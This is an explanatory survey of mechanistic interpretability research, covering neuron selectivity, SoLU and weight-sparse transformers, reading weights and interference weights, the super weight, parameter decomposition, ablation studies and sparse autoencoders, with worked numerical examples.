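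Sorting text into groups can by itself make a neuron look more selective. Suppose a neuron's 100 strongest activations in a large body of text fall on 40 different words. If a program first sorts the text into groups and measures the neuron only on a group containing eight different words, the neuron's strongest activations can fall on at most eight words. The neuron then looks at least five times as selective, although its weights are the same.

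So in those two models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from the choice of tokens and would appear with any sensible way of sorting them. The neurons are selective in the working model, but this doesn't show that training has given them simpler functions. The group has not run the check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the effect could be smaller because the router's choice depends much less on which token it is.

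### Training for readable units

To test whether making a model's units more readable lowers its accuracy, researchers can change readability deliberately and measure accuracy. Comparisons between existing models can't show this because the models differ in many ways at once.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos did this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020). They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of images with the index

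selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and b is its average activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on huskies and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires only on huskies has a selectivity of 1, and one that fires equally on every class has a selectivity of 0. They added this index to the training objective, so that training could penalise or reward selective units while also reducing errors.

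Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm. It raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy significantly in every network and dataset tested.

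This is good evidence that a network doesn't need class-specific units to classify well, and that forcing it to have more of them lowers its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about readability in general. A unit that detects curves is easy for people to understand, but it has low selectivity because many classes of objects have curves. A network trained to make every unit respond to a single class would lose such shared units, and this alone could explain the lower accuracy.

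Two methods that do not require a unit to represent a class gave more encouraging results. Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty on the size of activations, which encourages units to stay inactive unless they are useful. The units became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the units of a VGG network clearer but also more redundant, and it had little effect on two ResNets.

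For language models, Anthropic tried changing the activation function. In 2022, its researchers introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's sum by its share in a competition with the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

If a layer's four neurons have sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's share is 0.95, so its activation is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 and the others are zero. If the sums are instead 2, 2, 2 and 2, each neuron's share is a quarter and each activation is only 0.5. Both sets of sums have a length of 4, but the function leaves the first almost unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter of its length. This creates an incentive during training to put a feature in one neuron instead of spreading it over several.

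Raters who did not know which model a neuron came from quickly formed a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons in the SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, but after the researchers added a further normalisation step, overall performance was little or no worse than that of ordinary models.

The extra normalisation step may also have hidden part of the problem. It scales a layer's activations back up when they are small, so it can restore a feature that was spread over many neurons and shrunk by SoLU. The model can still use the feature, but a person looking for strong activations in single neurons is likely to miss it. The researchers found evidence that this was happening. The readable neurons were useful to study, but the share of neurons that people could interpret was a poor measure of how much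 of the model's computation those neurons explained.

OpenAI also found that training models with different activation functions raised the scores of GPT-4's descriptions. Its researchers have since trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. These models too are somewhat less capable, but their parts are easier to follow. Most developers of large language models instead chose gated neurons for their performance.

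## Reading weights in large networks

A label based on a unit's activations does not explain how the network produces those activations. The weights contain that information, but a weight is only a number connecting two units, so interpreting it requires knowing what both units do.

### From filters to labelled connections

In the first layer of an image network, every weight applies to an input with a known meaning. Each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so a program can draw the three weights at each position as a single coloured pixel. Drawn this way, AlexNet's first-layer filters are pictures of 11 by 11 pixels, and most show stripes, edges or blobs of colour. If a filter is light on the left and dark on the right, the picture shows that it responds to patches that are brighter on the left.

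Each position in AlexNet's second layer has 48 weights instead of three, too many to show directly as colours. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a quick substitute that compresses the input channels into three groups and shows these as red, green and blue. The pictures show whether a unit's weights form a regular spatial pattern, but not what the pattern detects. To show that, the researchers put a synthetic image of what activates each input unit next to its weights. They compare this to naming variables when reverse-engineering a compiled program. The labelled weights of one car unit in InceptionV1 show that it responds to windows above wheels.

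Any mistake in the neuron labels carries over to the interpretation of the weights. Olah and colleagues described the weights connecting a car detector to a set of dog units as a case of superposition. If those units instead detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, as Cammarata now argues, the weights have a different explanation.

InceptionV1 also has narrow layers that compress many channels into a few, which are often polysemantic. Voss and colleagues bypass these layers by multiplying the weight matrices on either side, which gives "expanded weights" between the wider layers. Expanded weights can reveal a simple structure, such as a unit that detects an absence of colour at its centre. The method fails for units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture in either direction. An earlier unit for fine texture excites such a unit in some contexts and inhibits it in others.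 The two effects cancel, as they did for 2|x|, so the expanded weight is close to zero.

### How InceptionV1 detects curves

The best-known algorithm that researchers have read from the weights of a large network uses the first five layers of InceptionV1 to detect curves. Layer 3b has ten units that each respond to curves at a particular angle. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced how the network builds these units. The first layer detects edges at various angles. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and early curves, and layer 3b combines those into curves.

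The weights follow the geometry of the curve. The unit for arches has positive weights from rising-line units on its left, level-line units at the top and falling-line units on its right, matching the slope of an arch at each position. Early curve units with the same orientation also excite it, while those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. For a curve at another angle, the same arrangement of weights is rotated to match. Someone who understands one of these detectors therefore largely understands the others, so a short description covers about 50,000 parameters.

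To test this account, one of the researchers set a new network's weights by hand, without looking at the original ones. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that rebuilds hundreds of neurons across the five layers. When the team showed both networks synthetic curves of various angles and radii, the hand-set detectors responded much like the learned ones.

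This is a stricter test than asking whether a label sounds right, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced a network that didn't detect curves. But the artificial network handled colours and textures poorly, so the account leaves out some of what the original weights do. Curves are also a favourable case, because their detectors are close to the input and form a regular family, and the circuit contains less than 1% of InceptionV1's parameters.

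### Weights between distant layers

In a transformer, no single learned weight connects a neuron to a neuron in a later layer. The first neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, and the second multiplies the stream by its own incoming weights, which form its input vector. The effective weight between them is the dot product of the two vectors:

effective weight = w · u

Suppose the first neuron's output vector w is (0.5, −0.2, 1) and the second neuron's input vector u is (2, 1, 0). The effective weight is 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. If the first neuron has an activation of 3, it adds 2.4 to the second neuron's sum, ignoring normalisation. The two neurons can be many layers apart, because the skip connections carry the vector forward unchanged. Rotating the stream's axes doesn't change the effective weight.

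These connections can far outnumber a model's parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which gives 496 pairs of layers and about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Each gated neuron has two input vectors, so the model has about 204 billion of these effective weights, or about 25 per parameter. This count excludes paths through attention, which let a neuron affect neurons at later tokens.

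Most of these numbers can't be zero, because thousands of vectors share a space of 4,096 dimensions. If all the vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions, a typical dot product would be about 0.016 in size. Among 102 billion pairs, nearly 60,000 would be more than five times that size by chance. These pairs would be at the top of a list sorted by effective weight, and with so many of them, some would probably look meaningful.

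### Connections that serve no function

Researchers use the term "interference weights" for connections that exist only because features share a space. In the toy model that stored three features in two numbers, for example, the matrix WᵀW connects each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to each of the other two with a weight of −0.5. The model needs the 1s to recover the features, but the −0.5s exist only because three arrows on a flat surface can't all be at right angles to each other.

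*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers several definitions of interference. One is the difference between the actual weight and the ideal weight that a larger network with room for every feature would have. Another depends on whether removing the weight makes the model worse. The two definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, the first counts the difference of −0.2 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as useful.

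They also trained two copies of a toy model from different random starting weights. The useful weights were similar in both copies, while the interference weights varied. In a more realistic toy model, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. Alternatives that take little compute include measuring how often a connection has an effect, or how large its average effect is on real data.

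In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear cases of interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. They then calculated the roughly 331 million direct connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and output scores.

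After "IN", the model can predict "E" to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the model's predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths strongly suppress "utions" in the texts where "IN" appears.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to sort such weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on real text. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved plausible capital-letter continuations to the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

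Large weights are sometimes helpful for interpreting a feature. For example, one feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters. Another feature, which fires on line breaks in code, was much harder to interpret from its weights. Its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text, but input through attention almost exactly cancelled them. The feature fires because attention detects code, while negative weights from other kinds of white space stop it from firing there.

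Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but still left tens of millions of connections to explain in a tiny model. In a random sample, nearly half the weights seemed to help at least slightly, although the estimates for many were uncertain. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total helpfulness, which is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count. They suspect that choosing better features would help more than filtering weights better.

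Measuring helpfulness also takes a lot of compute. The same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the researchers used a billion tokens of text for their random sample. Repeating this for every pair of neurons in Llama would be impractical.

### A single weight that can ruin a model

A few weights are far more important than any of these. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight of Llama-7B, an earlier Llama model, to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to that of guessing, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

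The weight is one of the outgoing weights of an early MLP layer and helps produce one enormous value in a single coordinate of the residual stream. Skip connections carry this value through the rest of the model. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to common words such as "the". The value is about the same whatever the prompt, so it carries almost no information about the text, but later layers depend on its presence.

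The super weight would therefore rank first by effectiveness or helpfulness, yet it explains almost nothing about why the model gives one answer rather than another. Ablation shows that a network relies on a weight, but to find out what the weight contributes, researchers have to compare its effects on different inputs.

### Training models with few connections

Another way to make weights readable is to train a model with far fewer of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models of Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

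To compare the models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still perform the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss.

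The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels that a layer reads or writes) and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

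A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets after a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This result meets Sharkey and colleagues' standard because the researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to predict behaviour on new inputs.

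The full circuits for harder tasks are larger and less tidy. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. When the total number of parameters was fixed, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models had a better trade-off, but the method has not worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

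They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one by training the two together, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids training a new model by splitting each weight matrix of an existing one into two sparse matrices.

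A small circuit can still give the wrong explanation of the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced OpenAI's main results but found evidence that the circuits differ from the full model's computation. The search favors any small set of parts that does the task, and freezing the other parts at their averages creates a network that never existed in training, so the set it finds could solve the task in a way the full model doesn't. In OpenAI's tests, removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance. This shows that the model depends on those parts, but not that it uses them as the isolated circuit does.

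### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain what weights do in a chosen task, but the same weight may do something else in other texts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across the model's usual kind of text. They removed a weight, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write rules as short Python functions.

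They then removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where a rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead could undo at most 25%. The rule could apply to at most half the tokens, which excluded rules such as "always". Finally, they repeated the test on ten new sets of text.

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
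|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. For dense models, nearly all the apparent successes failed on new text, so testing the rules on the text used to write them would have been badly misleading.

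In the code model, one weight matters only when the current word is "import" or "from". Removing it everywhere raised the average loss by only 0.0004, and restoring it on just those two words undid all of the damage. Unlike a super weight, it is easy to explain and the model can almost do without it. The weights also showed a neuron's function in more detail than its activations did. One neuron fires on numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguished numbers with one, two and three digits.

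These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Most depend only on the current token or its neighbours, and the Python functions can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Some of the weights that failed the test may therefore have a clear role that it could not describe.

### Layers that can be analysed from weights alone

Sparse training keeps the usual nonlinear functions, which make a weight's effect depend on the input. A bilinear layer removes this obstacle. It is a gated layer without the SiLU function, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums:

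activation = (g·x) × (u·x)

Multiplying this out gives a fixed number for every pair of inputs. For the two switches discussed earlier, a neuron with g = u = (1, −1) computes

(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

This equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The −2 is the interaction, which no coefficient in a simple linear model could represent. A reader can find it in the weights without running the network on any data.

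For a whole layer, the analyst chooses an output, such as the score for the digit 5, and adds up the pair effects of all the neurons in one table. Eigendecomposition then rewrites this table as a sum of squared patterns, each with a positive or negative strength. In the switch example, the only pattern is the difference between the two inputs. If a few strong patterns account for most of the table, a person can inspect them as if they were first-layer filters.

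Pearce, Dooms and colleagues did this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In networks that classify handwritten digits, the strongest patterns looked like pen strokes, and the researchers used them to design images that fooled the networks. They also found a circuit for negated sentiment, as in "not good", in a small language model trained on children's stories. The weights alone were not enough to identify the concepts in that circuit, so they needed sparse autoencoders to supply meaningful inputs and outputs.

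The largest model they converted was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually removed the nonlinear function from its gated neurons during further training, which raised the loss slightly, but they did not explain the model's circuits. The arithmetic of each bilinear layer is easy to write down, but a deep model multiplies the results of one layer in the next, so the number of possible interactions grows quickly with depth.

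### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition works on an existing model and doesn't assume that single weights are the right parts to study. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent that reads one direction, V, and writes another, U. Suppose one subcomponent adds x₁ + x₂ to the first output, and another adds x₁ − x₂ to both outputs. The combined matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, −1). When both inputs are 1, the first output is 2, and going by these weights, all of it comes from x₁. The decomposition gives the same output, but unlike the weights, it shows that only the subcomponent that reads x₁ + x₂ was active, since x₁ − x₂ is 0.

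Many different sets of components add up to the same matrix, so the method needs rules for choosing one. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible. The model should also need only a few of them for any one input. To find out which ones it needs, the method removes random combinations of the others, fully or partly, and checks whether the output stays the same.

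Testing combinations matters because components can cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the score by 5, but removing both changes nothing. A test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary components at once would not show that either one matters.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test stricter by searching for the combinations that do the most damage. This is the Goodfire method that Linsefors cited in the debate about superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, splitting all the matrices in its attention and MLP layers. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, 205 of which were needed for a typical token.

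Many of the subcomponents had clear functions, such as responding to words like "and" and "or". Some also spanned several parts of the architecture. One pair, which makes tokens attend to the ones just before them, was spread over several attention heads, so studying each head separately would have revealed only fragments of it. When allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the method still used about the same number. This is some evidence that it finds existing structure instead of creating ever narrower parts.

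The decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations changed the model's output moderately, but a longer one destroyed it. The researchers don't know how much resistance to such searches a good decomposition should have.

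An explanation also has to be larger to withstand the search. To explain why the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >", the researchers found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that worked when all the others were off, but failed completely when the search could switch unused ones back on. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, a circuit needed 162 subcomponents to withstand the search. Even this larger circuit shows only how strongly its parts influence one another, and can't calculate the answer without the original model.

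As a practical test, the researchers changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would end emoticons such as ":)" with an "o" instead, making a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else.

*Interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post that announced this work in May 2026, described the method as more or less ready to apply at scale. The largest language model the researchers have decomposed in full has less than 1% as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B.

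## Testing which units cause a behaviour

To find out whether a network uses a unit to reach a particular answer, researchers have to change the unit and see what happens to the output. Knowing what the unit responds to isn't enough, because a unit may fire on every photograph of a bed and still make no difference to whether the network recognises a bedroom.

### Switching off a unit

Ablation fixes a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero or its average, so that it no longer depends on the input. The resulting drop in performance on a set of test examples measures the unit's importance.

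When a test replaces a unit's activation with a constant, the result depends on the constant. Suppose a unit's activation is 5.0 on most photographs and 5.4 on photographs of tomatoes. Setting it to zero removes the extra 0.4 that carries information about tomatoes, but also the 5.0 that later layers always receive, so the network may fail on every photograph. Setting it to its average removes little more than the information about tomatoes. The same unit could therefore look vital when set to zero and minor when set to its average. Zero is the more natural choice for a unit that is at 10 on one photograph in 100 and at zero on the rest, because the average of 0.1 is a value the unit never takes.

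In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average in small image networks. They used zeros because averages did more damage. Arora and colleagues mainly used averages in their work on Llama, because zeros may put a language model into a state it never reaches in normal use. A finding is more reliable if it holds with both methods.

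Redundancy can hide a unit's role whichever constant researchers use. Suppose two units both output 1 on tomatoes, and the network answers "tomato" whenever their sum is above 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1 and the same answer, so testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though removing both changes the answer. Testing every pair would reveal such cases, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and some behaviours may have three or more backups, which pairwise tests would miss.

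### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the units that are easiest to label are also the most important. They measured each unit's selectivity for one class of images with the index described earlier, where 1 means the unit fires on a single class. They then removed units one at a time from three networks.

In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than units that responded to many classes.

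Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that relied heavily on single units tended to be worse. Networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels broke down sooner as units were removed than networks that could learn real patterns. Among 200 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new photographs were also less affected by ablation than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as curves.

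Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy over all classes was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes is hard to detect in the average because it lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

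For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. That figure may exaggerate the units' importance, because the worst result among 365 classes will look bad even if a unit changes predictions at random. The affected classes are better evidence. Removing a unit for waterfalls halved or nearly halved the network's success on waterfalls, and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In general, the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

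The two studies are compatible because a selective unit can be essential for a few classes and irrelevant to the rest, while a less selective unit may help a little with many classes and so have a larger average effect. Explaining why a network classified a particular photograph as a bedroom therefore requires the result for the bedroom class rather than the average across classes.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the test from single units to small groups. They used VGG-16, another scene classifier, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of them and measured accuracy on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

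| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The table shows that the network can hardly recognise ski resorts without the 20 units, so they are necessary. They are also nearly sufficient, since the network does almost as well as before with only those 20 left in the layer. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. On average, removing the top 20 units left accuracy at 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

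This comes close to an explanation in terms a person can check: the network recognises a ski resort by finding snow, mountains, trees and houses. But the experiment left all the earlier layers intact, so it doesn't explain how the network finds snow. Bau and colleagues also tested a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 units associated with trees erased more than half of the tree area, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

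Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn a unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), the study by Leavitt and Morcos described earlier, points out that the other units learned their weights while the removed one was still present. A network trained without it might have performed just as well. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units are important for learning during the first passes through the data, which ablating the finished network would also miss. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a study that removed several units at once found selectivity mildly beneficial, although removing single units had suggested otherwise.

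### Replacing neurons with learned features

All these experiments take the network's own units as the parts to test. If superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, no single ablation will isolate it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find such features. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few learned directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

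x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The first line is the encoder. It calculates how active each feature is, using the weights eᵢ and the biases b and cᵢ. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's activation by its direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training changes the weights to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

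The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature, and λ sets its strength. The directions all have length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

The two-neuron code from the section on superposition shows what the penalty does. In that code, a cat gave activations of (1, 0), a lamp (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild the car's activations by adding its "cat" and "lamp" features, each at an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If it also has a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can use that feature alone at an activation of 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours a separate "car" feature.

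The penalty also causes some reconstruction error. With λ at 0.1, the lowest total comes from an activation of 1.36 instead of 1.41, so the reconstruction falls slightly short of the original. In real SAEs, the error is much larger and includes whatever the learned features fail to capture. The original network's later layers can use that missing part, but an explanation based on the features omits it.

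Before the work in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried to train language models whose neurons were readable from the start. They gave this up partly because a neuron with several meanings can be useful even without superposition. Suppose four contexts are equally common, each has its own correct next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires in two unrelated contexts.

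They then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. One researcher rated examples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The examples covered weak as well as strong activations, because many neurons look clear only when strongly active. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

A test with a language model also favoured features over neurons. The model used a description of what activates a unit to predict which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is harder to pass by accident, because the SAE is not trained on what later layers do with the activations.

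One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who studied only the neurons would have had little reason to suspect that the model represented Arabic separately.

The human ratings covered only 162 features and neurons, and the researchers left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they rarely or never fired. The SAE was also incomplete. When its reconstruction replaced the neurons' activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from its MLP layer. An SAE with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%, but it used 256 features per neuron.

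### Would random parts do as well?

An SAE could find clear features even in a model that had learned nothing, because language itself has clear patterns. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling their model's weights and training another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

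Later work on larger models was less reassuring. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to pick out the tokens on which the feature fired. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models.

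A random network still gives the same token similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for "file" in it, and "the word file" is an easy description to get right. When Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. Features in later layers also tended to respond to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A high score therefore shows that a description fits, without showing that the model learned anything difficult.

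Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each input, recovered 43%.

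They then trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama language models with some parts fixed at random values. In one version the directions dᵢ could not change, in another they had to stay close to their random starting points, and in a third the encoder's weights were fixed.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
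| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs were not wholly random, since training could still adjust everything that was not fixed, and even a direction that had to stay "close" to its starting point could turn by up to 37 degrees. The results show that the usual tests can hardly distinguish a fully trained SAE from one that had much less freedom to learn, not that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features.

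### Which numbers count as neurons

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) report evidence that SAEs are better than neurons, even if they have all these faults. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a unit's activation separates concepts, such as the 14 categories of an encyclopedia dataset. Units of the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.41, and the features of a large SAE averaged 0.68. They also tried to suppress one concept without harming the others. With their most careful method, which weakens an activation according to how typical it is of the concept, SAE features gave better results in 38 of 40 comparisons. With the crude method of switching units off completely, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40.

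Part of the gap in the first measure comes from its definition, since any unit that fires on only one of the concepts automatically scores 1, and SAE features fire rarely. The larger problem is that the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, the hidden state of a transformer layer. As explained earlier, an engineer could rotate that stream without changing anything the model does, so there is little reason to expect its coordinates to be interpretable. The study shows that SAE features are clearer than those coordinates, but not how they compare with neurons in the MLP layers.

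Earlier studies of circuits had a similar problem. Arora and colleagues point out that these studies usually compared SAE features with MLP outputs instead of MLP activations. The activations are the values of the individual neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. To produce the outputs, the layer multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector and sums the results, giving 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream.

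Suppose only one neuron in a layer affects the answer, and its output vector is (1, −1, 1, 1). An explanation in terms of activations needs a single number, while one in terms of outputs needs all four coordinates, each of which also contains contributions from other neurons. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could do a grammar task, sets of activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of outputs.

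### Tracing a circuit of neurons

The grammar task was subject–verb agreement. A model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measured the model's preference m as the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one.

Ablating each of Llama's 458,752 neurons in turn would require a separate run for every neuron and every example. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the slopes that backpropagation calculates:

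attribution = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × slope of m

If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8.

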